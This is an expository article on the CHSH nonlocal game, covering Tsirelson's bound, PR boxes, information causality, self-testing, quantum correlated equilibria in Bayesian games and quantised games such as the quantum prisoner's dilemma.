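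The players' results have the same probabilities whoever measures first. In the sample round above, Alice's measurement swung Bob's arrow to 45 degrees, as if her particle had sent his a message. If Bob measures first, his result swings Alice's arrow instead, and every number in the table stays the same, because the formula uses the angle between the two directions but not the order of the measurements. Relativity also makes it hard to say which particle would be the sender. Milchtaich points out that when two measurements are far enough apart and close enough in time, observers moving in different directions disagree about which came first, and he concludes that neither can have caused the other.

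A hidden influence would also have to be oddly limited. If Bob could learn Alice's type from it, they could win every round. It would have to raise their winning rate to 85.4 per cent while leaving each player's own results as random as fair coin tosses.

None of this rules out such an influence, because at least one working theory includes one. In the theory that Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. In this theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the setting of one device affects the result at a distant one. Bell's theorem does not exclude the theory, because it rules out only hidden variables that act locally. The players still cannot use the influence to send messages. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, connect this to a limit on what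 anyone can learn about the underlying state, and say that if people cannot use the influence to signal, they also cannot predict results better than the quantum probabilities allow.

The calculation therefore rules out one of the two popular explanations, ready-made answers that don't depend on the other player's type. Hidden influences, the other explanation, remain possible, but the players cannot detect or use them.

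### What interpretations of quantum theory add

Physicists who agree on every number above still disagree about what happens in a round. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* gives the results of a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists. The largest group, 36 per cent, favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. On this view, an unmeasured property has no settled value, so there is no fact about what answer Alice would have got with the type she did not receive. Milchtaich similarly writes that the question of what she would have got has no meaning.

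Another 17 per cent preferred epistemic interpretations, which treat the quantum state as a summary of someone's information. On this view, when Alice sees her result, she updates what she expects from Bob, and nothing at Bob's end needs to change. Fifteen per cent chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. *Bell Inequality and Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2015) argues that Bell's work should lead us to believe in parallel worlds, which make action at a distance unnecessary. Bell's proof assumes that each measurement has only one result, which is not the case in the many-worlds interpretation.

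Bohm's theory was supported by 7 per cent. About 4 per cent chose spontaneous collapse theories, in which the quantum state fully describes the particles but the usual laws are incomplete. These theories add a physical process that removes all but one of the possible results during a measurement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* explains.

Thirty-nine per cent of respondents said that measuring one entangled particle has a real and instant effect on the other. This figure is hard to interpret. The physicist Flaminia Giacomini told *Nature* that a physical influence faster than light would conflict with special relativity, but that some of these respondents may have meant only that their own information changed instantly. Only 24 per cent thought that their favoured interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct, while the others regarded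 it as adequate or as a useful tool.

Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026) disagree with one another in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, although all three accept the same mathematics and experiments and deny that the unmeasured answers exist alongside the measured ones. Richard Gill takes the randomness in each round to be a basic feature of the world. Inge Helland traces the puzzle to a limit on what any observer can hold in mind at once. Bart Jongejan proposes hidden variables, one for each particle, whose joint probabilities depend on both players' directions, so he gives up the assumption that the advice is independent of the types. He denies that this requires a conspiracy. In 2012 Gill argued that physicists should give up realism and keep locality, but he now calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy.

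## Why no quantum strategy wins more than that

The strategy in the previous section uses one pair of qubits and four measurement directions. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that the players could not do better by sharing more entangled particles or making more complicated measurements. For any quantum strategy, S is at most 2√2, so the players win at most 85.4 per cent of rounds. This limit is called *Tsirelson's bound*.

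### Squaring the CHSH operator

Quantum theory represents a measurement with results +1 and −1 by a matrix. For a qubit measured along a direction α, the matrix leaves an arrow along α unchanged and reverses an arrow at right angles to it. Applying the matrix twice restores every arrow, so its square is the identity matrix, written 1. The square is also the identity for larger systems.

Let A0 and A1 be the matrices for Alice's two types, and B0 and B1 the matrices for Bob's. In the proof of the 75 per cent limit these symbols stood for numbers, so the order of multiplication did not matter, but it can matter for matrices. Alice's matrices act on her particles and Bob's act on his, so A0B0 = B0A0, and the same holds for any other pair of one matrix from each player. But A0A1 may differ from A1A0. The difference A0A1 − A1A0 is called the *commutator* of A0 and A1 and is written [A0, A1]. Two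 measurements *commute* when their commutator is zero.

S is the average value of the CHSH operator

C = A0B0 + A0B1 + A1B0 − A1B1 = A0(B0 + B1) + A1(B0 − B1).

Squaring it, and using A0² = A1² = 1, gives

C² = (B0 + B1)² + (B0 − B1)² + A0A1(B0 + B1)(B0 − B1) + A1A0(B0 − B1)(B0 + B1).

The first two terms add up to 2B0² + 2B1², which is 4. In the third term, (B0 + B1)(B0 − B1) = −[B0, B1], because B0² and B1² cancel. The fourth term has the same factors in the opposite order, which gives +[B0, B1]. Therefore

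C² = 4 − [A0, A1][B0, B1].

None of the four matrices can lengthen an arrow, so the products A0A1 and A1A0 can't either, and their difference can stretch an arrow by a factor of at most 2. The same is true of Bob's difference, so the last term can contribute at most 2 × 2 = 4, and C² is at most 8. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so S² is also at most 8, and S is at most 2√2.

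*Entanglement and Its Verification* (Giese, 2025) gives the same proof with a plus sign in front of the commutators, because it puts the minus sign of the CHSH sum on a different correlation. *A formalization of the CHSH inequality and Tsirelson's upper-bound in Isabelle/HOL* (Echenim and Mhalla, 2023) checks the argument by computer. Such a check is worthwhile because errors have gone unnoticed in published quantum information theory proofs, including one about provers who share entanglement.

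If Alice's two measurements commute, or Bob's do, the last term is zero. Then C² = 4, and S cannot exceed 2, in line with the previous section. The formula also shows how the advantage grows. For qubits measured in a plane, with an angle γ between Alice's two directions and δ between Bob's, the largest possible S is

2√(1 + |sin 2γ × sin 2δ|).

Suppose Bob keeps his directions 45 degrees apart and Alice varies hers.

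| Angle between Alice's directions | Largest S | Winning probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.750 |
| 10° | 2.32 | 0.790 |
| 22.5° | 2.61 | 0.827 |
| 45° | 2.83 | 0.854 |
| 90° | 2 | 0.750 |

At 90 degrees, Alice makes the same measurement for both types but with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so the commutator is zero again.

### A box that wins every round

The proof relies on the mathematics of quantum theory. The ban on faster-than-light messages does not by itself rule out winning more often. In *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory*, Rohrlich and Popescu (1995) noted that special relativity follows from two axioms and asked whether quantum theory follows from this ban and the existence of correlations that break the CHSH inequality. They found that it does not, and their counterexample is now called the *PR box*.

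A PR box has one terminal for Alice and one for Bob. Each player enters a type and gets back an action, with these probabilities:

| Types | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1,1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The actions match in the first row and differ in the second, so the players win every round and S = 4. Neither player can use the box to send a message, because each gets a 0 with probability 1/2 in both rows, whatever the other enters. The adviser in the section on the 75 per cent limit produced the same table by knowing both types, but a PR box would produce it without anyone seeing both.

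Rohrlich and Popescu's own version is closer to a physics experiment. In the angles used here, their imaginary particles always match when the players' directions are 22.5 degrees apart and never match at 67.5 degrees, so the four directions of the quantum strategy win every time. Rohrlich and Popescu note that others had already seen that S could reach 4 without signalling, among them Khalfin and Tsirelson, and Rastall, in 1985.

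Suppose a PR box works with probability v and otherwise gives the players two independent coin tosses, so that S = 4v. Players with shared random numbers can imitate this box up to v = 0.5, and players with entangled particles can imitate it up to v = 0.707. The ban on signalling does not imply either limit.

### Information causality

*Quantum prepare-and-measure scenarios* (2026) explains that physicists look for a further principle because the postulates of quantum theory are abstract mathematics with little direct physical meaning. One candidate is *information causality*, which Marcin Pawłowski and colleagues proposed in 2009. Under this principle, if Alice sends Bob m bits, he can gain access to at most m bits of information about her data, even if they share particles or boxes.

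A PR box would break this rule. Suppose Alice has two random bits, r0 and r1, and may send Bob one bit. Bob wants to know one of the two, but Alice doesn't know which. She enters r0 XOR r1 into the box, gets a, and sends the message r0 XOR a. Bob enters 0 if he wants r0 and 1 if he wants r1, gets b, and computes the message XOR b, which equals r0 XOR (a XOR b). If he entered 0, a XOR b is 0, so he gets r0. If he entered 1, a XOR b is r0 XOR r1, so he gets r1. He can learn only one of the bits, but he can choose which after the message arrives. Information causality limits the total of what he could learn under each choice, and here that total is two bits from a one-bit message.

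With a faulty box Bob is right with probability (1 + v)/2. For two bits of data, the total then exceeds one bit only if the box wins more than about 89 per cent of CHSH rounds, so this simple test leaves a gap above the quantum limit. Longer data closes it. With four bits, Alice encodes each pair as above and then uses a third box to encode the two messages as one. Bob needs two boxes to decode the bit he wants, and he is right with probability (1 + v²)/2. With 2ᵏ bits he needs k boxes and is right with probability (1 + vᵏ)/2. Each bit then contributes at least v²ᵏ/(2 ln 2) bits of information, so the total is at least

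(2v²)ᵏ / (2 ln 2).

If 2v² is greater than 1, this grows without limit as k increases, although Alice still sends only one bit. Information causality therefore requires v ≤ 1/√2, or equivalently S ≤ 2√2. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) reports that quantum behaviours always obey this principle, so it gives the exact quantum limit for the CHSH game.

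Researchers have also asked whether the principle explains the rest of quantum behaviour. Gachechiladze and Miklin (2026), in *Information Causality Characterizes the Set of Quantum Correlations*, strengthened it by letting Alice's bits be correlated, sending her message through a noisy channel and counting everything Bob receives instead of only his guess. From this they derived a known condition on all four correlations together. When each player's actions are fair coin tosses, the condition is

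|arcsin E(0,0) + arcsin E(0,1) + arcsin E(1,0) − arcsin E(1,1)| ≤ 180°,

along with the three versions that put the minus sign elsewhere. It describes exactly what entangled players can achieve. For example, if they always match on the first three pairs of types, they must always match on the fourth. For actions that are not fair coin tosses, nobody yet knows whether the strengthened principle rules out everything that quantum theory does.

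A game designer cannot rely on information causality to find the quantum limit of a larger game. Pompili and Weilenmann (2026), in *Information causality does not single out the set of quantum correlations*, constructed a behaviour for players with three types and two actions each. It obeys every known version of information causality, for data of any length and any number of copies, but no quantum strategy can produce it. Information causality therefore cannot fully explain the limits of quantum correlations. The derivation of the CHSH limit still holds, and this behaviour gives no advantage in the CHSH game.

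### A perfect score identifies the particles

There is a second proof of Tsirelson's bound, which also shows what players must be doing if they reach it. Multiplying out the squares confirms that

2√2 − C = (1/√2) × [ (A0 − (B0 + B1)/√2)² + (A1 − (B0 − B1)/√2)² ].

The average of a square cannot be negative, so S cannot exceed 2√2. If S equals 2√2, both squares must average zero. Then A0 has the same effect on the players' shared state as (B0 + B1)/√2, and A1 has the same effect as (B0 − B1)/√2. Reversing the order in which these two combinations of Bob's matrices are multiplied flips the sign of their product. Alice's measurements must therefore satisfy A0A1 = −A1A0 on the shared state, as two qubit measurements 45 degrees apart do. The only two-qubit state that fits both conditions is the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

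So the maximum quantum score identifies both the state and the measurements, up to changes that each player could make alone, such as rotating all of their own directions or adding unused particles. This is called *self-testing*. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier could check the equipment from the types and actions alone, provided that the devices cannot communicate and do not know the types in advance. The result also guarantees privacy, because an outsider's particles cannot be correlated with a pair in this state. According to *Physical characterization of quantum devices from nonlocal correlations* (2013), the CHSH result was the first reported example of self-testing, though it predates the name.

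No real device scores exactly 2√2. Orthey and Stobińska-Moretto (2026), in *Robust self-testing of a maximally entangled qubit pair with arbitrary binary measurements*, proved that if S is ε below 2√2, the state and the measurements differ from the ideal ones by at most a constant times √ε. Their proof covers imperfect measurements, whose matrices need not square to 1. But the constant is about 135, and the distance between two states is at most 2, so the bound is informative only when S is within about 0.0002 of the maximum. At S = 2.69, the best score of one optical scheme they consider, the bound is about 50.

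One can say much more by asking about the state alone. Jędrzej Kaniewski proved in 2016 that players with a given S can always extract, by separate operations on their own particles, a pair whose overlap with the ideal state is at least

0.692 × S − 0.957.

An overlap of 1 means a perfect pair. An overlap of 1/2 means nothing, because two unentangled qubits can have it.

| S | Winning probability | Guaranteed overlap |
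|---|---|---|
| 2.11 | 0.764 | 0.50 |
| 2.645 (measured by Pappa and colleagues) | 0.831 | 0.87 |
| 2.69 | 0.836 | 0.90 |
| 2√2 | 0.854 | 1 |

An earlier method needed S above 2.57 to guarantee an overlap of more than one half, according to *Probing the robustness of various self-testing protocols for multipartite entangled states* (2026). The threshold of 2.11 cannot be lowered much further, because *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits* (2024) reports a proof that no such guarantee is possible below about 2.05. Any score above 2 shows that the players share entanglement, but a score just above 2 gives very little information about what kind.

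### When the types are not equally likely

The limits so far assume that the referee tosses fair coins. Let p be the probability that x = 0 and q the probability that y = 0, with the two types still independent. It is enough to consider the case where p and q are both at least 1/2, because relabelling types and actions turns every other case into this one.

As before, players without entanglement do best with a plan that loses only on the rarest pair of types. That pair is now (1, 1), so they always answer 0 and win with probability

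1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Lawson, Linden and Popescu (2010), in *Biased nonlocal quantum games*, found the quantum limit. While pq is less than 1/2, it is

1/2 + √(p² + (1 − p)²) × √(q² + (1 − q)²) / √2.

Once pq reaches 1/2, entangled players do no better than players who always answer 0.

| p = q | Best without entanglement | Best with entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7500 | 0.8536 |
| 0.6 | 0.8400 | 0.8677 |
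| 0.7 | 0.9100 | 0.9101 |
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Lawson and colleagues wrote that they would like some intuition for why entanglement stops helping, for example at p = q = 3/4. A geometric version of the calculation supplies some. For the entangled pair, E(x, y) is the cosine of twice the angle between the players' directions. It is therefore the inner product of two arrows of length one, a_x for Alice and b_y for Bob, drawn at twice the measurement angles. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the average payoff is

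p a0·(q b0 + (1 − q) b1) + (1 − p) a1·(q b0 − (1 − q) b1).

Alice does best by pointing a0 along the first bracket and a1 along the second. If the brackets have lengths u and v, she gets pu + (1 − p)v. Bob's choice of directions changes u and v but not u² + v², which is always 2(q² + (1 − q)²). For that fixed sum, the best ratio is u/v = p/(1 − p), which gives the quantum limit above. But Bob cannot make u/v larger than 1/(2q − 1), its value when his two directions coincide. When pq exceeds 1/2, he cannot achieve the best ratio, so he does best by making the same measurement for both types. There is then no quantum advantage, because his measurements commute.

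The prior can also make the types correlated. Suppose the pair (1, 1) has probability r and the other three are equally likely. Starting from four identical directions, the players can open up the ladder of the previous section by a small step δ. This costs them about (1 − r)δ² on the three pairs where they should match and gains them about 9rδ² on the fourth, since the ends of the ladder are three steps apart. The trade pays only if r is more than 1/10. For any prior, with P11 as the smallest of the four probabilities, Lawson and colleagues found that entanglement is useless exactly when

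1/P00 + 1/P01 + 1/P10 ≤ 1/P11.

A PR box would still win every round, so it remains useful where entangled particles are not.

How often each pair of types comes up doesn't matter to a physicist who only wants to test the CHSH inequality, because the physicist computes each correlation separately. It matters a great deal in economic examples, where players care about their average payoff and types such as high or low demand are seldom equally likely. For example, if each player independently has type 0 with probability 3/4 and the game keeps the CHSH rule with equal prizes, entangled particles give the players no advantage.

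The designer can correct this by changing the prizes, because the average payoff depends only on each pair's probability multiplied by its prize. In this example the four pairs have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so prizes of 1, 3, 3 and 9 give them equal weight again. Entangled players then once more win 85.4 per cent of the largest possible average prize, compared with 75 per cent for players without entanglement.

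## From winning a game to being in equilibrium

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed on a plan and carried it out. Game theorists also ask whether each player would want to carry out their part, given what they know when they act. To ask this about the CHSH game, we give each player a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which makes it a common-payoff Bayesian game. Each player has four pure strategies, and this table gives each player's average payoff for every combination.

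| | Bob: always 0 | Bob: always 1 | Bob: copy type | Bob: flip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: always 0** | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Alice: always 1** | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Alice: copy type** | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Alice: flip type** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Each pair of plans wins on either three of the four pairs of types or only one, so every cell pays 1/2 or −1/2. Neither player can gain by leaving a cell that pays 1/2, so all eight of those cells are Nash equilibria. Entangled players average 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is more than any cell pays. They can do this because they never choose a row or a column, which would fix an action for both types. Alice gets an action only for the type she has.

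The entangled strategy is also an equilibrium. If Bob keeps measuring at 22.5 and −22.5 degrees and Alice measures at angle α, her expected payoff is cos 2α/√2 when her type is 0 and sin 2α/√2 when it is 1. The first is largest at 0 degrees and the second at 45 degrees, which are the directions she already uses. Tsirelson's bound gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on the angles. If Alice changes her measurement, the players are still using a quantum strategy, and no quantum strategy has an expected payoff above the 1/√2 they already get. Since Alice and Bob have the same payoff, she can't gain by changing. For the same reason, the best strategy that a given kind of advice allows is an equilibrium in any common-payoff game.

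### Five kinds of equilibrium

Auletta and colleagues compare kinds of advice by imagining a mediator. Each player sends the mediator a private message, receives a private signal and then acts. The players are in equilibrium if nobody can gain by sending a different message, responding differently to the signal, or both. We need only consider players who report their types and receive a recommended action, because the mediator can do any further calculation for them. The kinds of equilibrium differ in how the mediator may use the reports.

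In a *communication equilibrium*, there is no restriction on how the mediator uses the players' types to choose recommendations. For the CHSH game, the mediator could always recommend 0 to Alice and x AND y to Bob, where x is Alice's type and y is Bob's, so that they win every round. But when Bob's type is 1, his recommendation equals Alice's type, so he learns it.

A *belief-invariant equilibrium* rules this out. The mediator may still use both reports, but the probabilities of each player's signals must be the same whatever the other player's type is. A mediator who simulates a PR box meets this condition, and the players again win every round.

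In a *quantum correlated equilibrium*, the mediator only sends out particles and needs no reports from the players. Each player must have no reason to make a measurement other than the one the plan assigns to their type. This includes measurements the plan doesn't assign to any type, so it is not enough to compare the two agreed directions.

In a *classical correlated equilibrium*, the mediator sends ordinary random signals that do not depend on the types, such as the result of one coin toss for both players to follow. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players' signals are also independent of each other, so each player could toss their own coin instead.

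| Equilibrium | Who learns a player's type | Example in the CHSH game | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | nobody | both always play 0 | 1/2 |
| Classical correlated | nobody | both play the result of one coin toss | 1/2 |
| Quantum correlated | nobody | measure an entangled pair | 1/√2 |
| Belief-invariant | the mediator | copy a PR box | 1 |
| Communication | the mediator, and perhaps the other player | Alice plays 0, Bob plays x AND y | 1 |

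Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Particles can carry ordinary signals if the source prepares them in definite states and every type makes the same measurement. A mediator could replace the particles by asking the players which measurements they want to make and drawing results with the probabilities the particles would give. All five classes are distinct in the CHSH game, since each example in the table lies outside the class in the row above, but their best average payoffs take only three values. Shared coins change how the players act without raising the best average.

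The quantum row is the last in which no player has to reveal their type. As far as anyone knows, entangled particles allow the strongest correlations players can have without telling a mediator their types. Auletta and colleagues suggest that this could matter to firms that would gain by coordinating but do not want to disclose trade secrets.

A larger class of equilibria can be easier to work with. For common-payoff games, linear programming finds the best belief-invariant equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Finding the best classical correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none known. To check a proposed quantum equilibrium, one can fix the measurements of all players but one and compute that player's best measurement for each type.

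A local behaviour that belongs to a communication equilibrium does not obviously belong to a classical correlated equilibrium too. To reproduce the behaviour with ordinary signals, the source has to give each player a list with an action for every type, and a player who sees the whole list may learn enough from it to want to disobey. Auletta and colleagues noticed this possible gap in 2017 but could not say whether it existed. Later sections describe games that settle the question.

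The meaning of "correlated equilibrium" also varies between papers. Milchtaich uses it for a much wider class, in which the source of advice may know the players' types without asking. Winning every round of the CHSH game is therefore a correlated equilibrium in his sense, with a payoff of 1. Most of the quantum literature uses the term for what he calls a "strategy correlated equilibrium", for which the best payoff is 1/2. His wider class also includes outcomes that are not communication equilibria, because players would lie if the mediator had to ask for their types. Wang and colleagues count eleven notions of correlated equilibrium in Bayesian games.

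### Payoffs as Bell expressions

The limits in the last column of the table come from Bell inequalities, as such limits do in Bayesian games in general. Brunner and Linden (2012), in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory*, start from the formula for a player's expected payoff, which is the sum of the probabilities p(a, b | x, y), each multiplied by the fixed number P(x, y) × u(a, b, x, y). A Bell inequality limits a sum of this kind for local behaviours, and the largest value they can reach is the most that a player can earn with classical advice. The same applies to a weighted sum of two players' payoffs.

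Weighted sums matter when the players want different things. In one of Brunner and Linden's examples, the winning rule is that of the CHSH game, but Alice's type decides who gets paid. If x = 0, Alice gets 4 for a win and −4 for a loss, and Bob gets nothing. If x = 1, Bob gets these amounts and Alice gets nothing. Their average payoffs are

Alice: E(0,0) + E(0,1), and Bob: E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Either player can get 2 with a classical strategy, and neither player can get more by any means, so one player's payoff alone cannot show a Bell inequality violation. But the two payoffs add up to S, so their sum is at most 2 with classical advice. With the usual entangled pair and measurements, each player gets √2, which brings the sum to 2√2.

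Brunner and Linden present this pair of payoffs as attainable but do not call it an equilibrium, and it is not one. Bob is paid only when x = 1, and Alice then measures at 45 degrees. If he switches to 45 degrees for y = 0 and −45 degrees for y = 1, he wins all of those rounds and his payoff rises from √2 to 2. When x = 0, Alice measures at 0 degrees, which is 45 degrees away from both of Bob's new directions, so she wins half the time and her payoff falls to 0. The players could get √2 each only if Bob kept to the agreement for some reason other than self-interest. With a PR box, they would both get the maximum payoff of 2.

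Another of their examples concerns two companies that may bid on a piece of land and would share the profit equally. One company knows whether the resource under the land would be cheap or expensive to extract, and the other knows whether market supply is low or high. Profit is highest when cost and supply are both low, and if both are high, a bid leads to bankruptcy. If both companies bid, they pay twice, so they would like exactly one to bid, and only when conditions are good enough. Each company can earn at most 1.5 with classical advice and about 1.5365 with entangled particles, a gain of only 2.4 per cent. The quantum strategy is an equilibrium because the companies have the same payoff and no other quantum strategy would give them more.

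The economist La Mura had made the connection with correlated equilibrium several years earlier, in *Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals*, which gave one of the first definitions of a quantum correlated equilibrium and a game to go with it. In the game, two players each independently receive one of three types, A, B or C, with equal probability, and say yes or no. If they give the same answer, each gets 9 when their types differ but loses 900 when their types are the same. If their answers differ, each gets nothing.

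The penalty is so large that players with the same type must never agree, so Bob's plan must be the reverse of Alice's. Alice has three types and only two answers, so at least two of her types give the same answer. Suppose Alice's types A and B say yes and her type C says no. Bob's types A and B must say no and his type C must say yes. The players agree when exactly one of them is type C, which happens in four of the nine cases, and they earn an average of 4.

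The players can share an entangled state that gives opposite results whenever both measure along the same direction. Each type has its own direction, the same for both players, and the three directions are 60 degrees apart in the convention used here. Players with the same type then never agree. Players with different types agree with probability sin² 60°, or 3/4, so the average payoff is 6/9 × 3/4 × 9 = 4.5. La Mura describes the three measurement axes as orthogonal, but then players with different types would agree only half the time and the average payoff would be 3. A probability of 3/4 requires spin axes 120 degrees apart in one plane, which correspond to the 60 degrees above.

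The penalty also makes the gain fragile. If faulty equipment made players agree in even one of every 600 rounds in which they have the same type, they would lose the advantage over classical advice.

In La Mura's definition, a player chooses which measurement to make as well as what to say. Ordinary game theory doesn't need to model the reading of a signal, because reading it carries no penalty and doesn't change it, whereas measuring a particle does change the particle. La Mura notes that the quantum definition goes beyond the classical one only if some of the available measurements do not commute.

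### Any advantage in behaviour gives a game

Brunner and Linden's translation also works in reverse. A behaviour that shared random numbers cannot reproduce corresponds to a point outside the local polytope. For any such point there is a flat surface, called a *separating hyperplane*, with the point on one side and the whole polytope on the other. In two dimensions, this is a straight line between a polygon and a point outside it.

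Such a surface comes with sixteen numbers c(a, b, x, y). If we multiply each by p(a, b | x, y) and add the results, the total is larger for the new behaviour than for any local one. Milchtaich reads these numbers as payoffs. If every pair of types can occur, we can give both players the payoff c(a, b, x, y)/P(x, y), and the total becomes their expected payoff. So a behaviour is non-local exactly when, under some common payoff function, it gives a higher expected payoff than every local behaviour.

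The relabelled PR box from the discussion of Fine's theorem is an example. It wins only half the rounds of the CHSH game, but the Bell inequality with the minus sign on E(1,0) separates it from the polytope. Using that inequality's coefficients as payoffs gives a game in which the players should differ on (1,0) and match otherwise, and the box wins every round of this game.

The behaviour we started with need not be an equilibrium of the new game, because a player might do better with a different measurement. Any such improvement also benefits the other player, so a best quantum strategy is an equilibrium. Such a strategy exists in a game as small as the CHSH game, and it gives a higher payoff than any classical advice can.

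Milchtaich thinks this makes the result too easy. Someone who wants to demonstrate a quantum advantage first finds a behaviour that is physically impossible without particles, and then rewards the players for producing it. He calls such payoffs tailor-made. In his view, these examples are really about *game forms*, which specify types and actions but no payoffs. Economists usually take what people want as given instead, and ask which outcomes can result. A physically possible outcome may still fail because someone prefers not to play their part.

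The objection applies fully to the CHSH game, where incentive compatibility follows from the common payoff. It also applies to La Mura's game, whose payoffs, La Mura says, are designed to exploit a violated Bell inequality. The objection invalidates neither calculation, and the players do earn more with particles. But an economist can learn little from these examples about whether players would still follow quantum advice when they could gain by ignoring it. Brunner and Linden's game with alternating payments shows that they might not. A more demanding test is to find games in which players gain by following the advice even though they disagree about the outcome, or in which they would disobey it if they knew more.

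### Why the players need private information

Both kinds of game need private information. Zhang's theorem in *Quantum Strategic Game Theory* (2010) rules out a quantum advantage in games of complete information. In those games, the source could make the measurements itself and send the players the results. Deckelbaum gives a short proof in *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games* (2018) that the players would still have no reason to deviate from those results.

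Suppose Alice and Bob share particles and are in equilibrium. Each may process their particles in a complicated way before choosing an action, but they can always rearrange the steps so that a single fixed measurement comes last. The source can take over these steps and send each player the resulting action as a recommendation. If Alice could gain by playing 1 whenever she is told to play 0, she could also have gained by measuring her particles and making the same switch, so the players would not have been in equilibrium. The recommendations therefore form a classical correlated equilibrium.

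The quantum advantage in the CHSH game is consistent with Zhang's theorem, which applies to players who choose a whole plan, including an action for the type they turn out not to have. The table at the start of this section describes CHSH in this way, as a game of complete information in which each player chooses one of four plans. Quantum advice cannot help there, and no mixture of the cells gives a payoff above 1/2. But Alice cannot fill in such a plan from one particle, because she would need the results of two incompatible measurements.

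Quantum advice, then, requires a player to learn something after the particles have left the source and to choose a measurement based on it. This information can come from other players' moves instead of from types drawn by nature. Deckelbaum built a multi-stage game that starts with no private types. It adapts a well-known game that three players can always win with entangled particles but not without them, and adds a fourth player who has an incentive to choose the three players' questions at random. The three see their questions only during play, and entanglement again lets them win every time. In his model, no classical mediator can achieve this result, even by sending each recommendation only when the player needs it.

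Without private types, replacing ordinary signals with particles can even do harm. Suppose Alice and Bob have no types and each get 6 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. A mediator recommends (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1), each with probability 1/3. This is a correlated equilibrium, though a poor one, and pays 4 on average. A player told to play 0 knows that the other will play 1. A player told to play 1 thinks the other is equally likely to play either action, and has nothing to gain by switching. Now let the players share two qubits in the state

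(|01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩) / √3,

and measure them at 0 degrees. The actions have the same odds as before. But Alice can measure at 45 degrees instead, which makes the actions differ with probability 5/6 and raises her payoff to 5. So the original arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. Deckelbaum proved that no larger shared state would repair it.

This result is consistent with the ordering of the five classes because Deckelbaum allows only *pure* states, for which nobody outside the pair holds any further information about the particles. The definition used by Auletta and colleagues also lets the source pick the state at random and keep the choice secret. This is enough to turn any ordinary signals into quantum ones, but the players must trust the source to keep the secret.

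### Games whose moves are quantum

In the games described so far, Alice and Bob choose between 0 and 1 and use the particles only to help them decide. Many papers on "quantum games" instead study *quantised* games, in which the moves themselves are operations on a quantum system.

The idea goes back to a 1999 coin game by David Meyer, described in *Quantum games* (Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues, 2018). The coin is a qubit that starts as |0⟩. The first player moves it, the second flips it or leaves it alone, and the first moves it again and wins if it ends as |0⟩. If the first player can use quantum moves, they win every time. They turn the qubit's state to 45 degrees, halfway between |0⟩ and |1⟩, where a flip, which swaps the two, has no effect, and then turn it back on their second move.

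In the same year, the physicists Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein published a method for quantising any game with two players and two actions, and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

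In the quantised version, a referee entangles two qubits and gives one to each player. Each player performs an operation on their qubit and returns it. The referee then reverses the entangling step and measures both qubits, and the two results determine the payoffs. Leaving the qubit alone counts as cooperating (C) and flipping it counts as defecting (D). If the players had only these two moves, they would be playing the ordinary game. But they may also use other operations, including one called Q. With Q added, the payoffs are these:

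| | C | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Q** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two players who both defect are no longer in equilibrium, since either could switch to Q and get 5. If both play Q, each gets 3 and neither can gain by changing to C or D, so the dilemma seems solved.

In *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, van Enk and Pike objected that nothing in such a table is quantum mechanical, because a referee could offer the players three buttons and pay them according to the table. They also objected that the table describes a new game and does not solve the old one. A third option doesn't help a prisoner who may only confess or deny. They contrasted this with Shor's quantum algorithm, which factors the number it is given. They also noted that the players return their qubits to one place for the final measurement, so the game does not use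 correlations between distant measurements.

Frackiewicz (2020), in *Nonclassical rules in quantum games*, replied to the first point. A table with one added move leaves out interference, which appears when players may use the whole range of rotations between C and D. In one example, Bob plays a particular quantum move against which Alice averages 4 whether she cooperates, defects, or tosses a coin between the two. But if she uses the rotation halfway between C and D, she gets 5 for certain. Against an opponent who uses only C and D, this rotation would be no different from the coin toss. Because of interference, some equilibria in the small table disappear in the full game. Frackiewicz also ran the relevant operations on an IBM quantum computer, which gave the predicted result with probability close to 1.

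This shows that three buttons are not enough to represent the whole scheme, but not that a classical version is impossible. Van Enk and Pike had already allowed for one in which the players write down their operations and the referee calculates the result, and efficiency does not matter in a game this small. The reply also does not answer their second point, because a game with more moves is still a different game.

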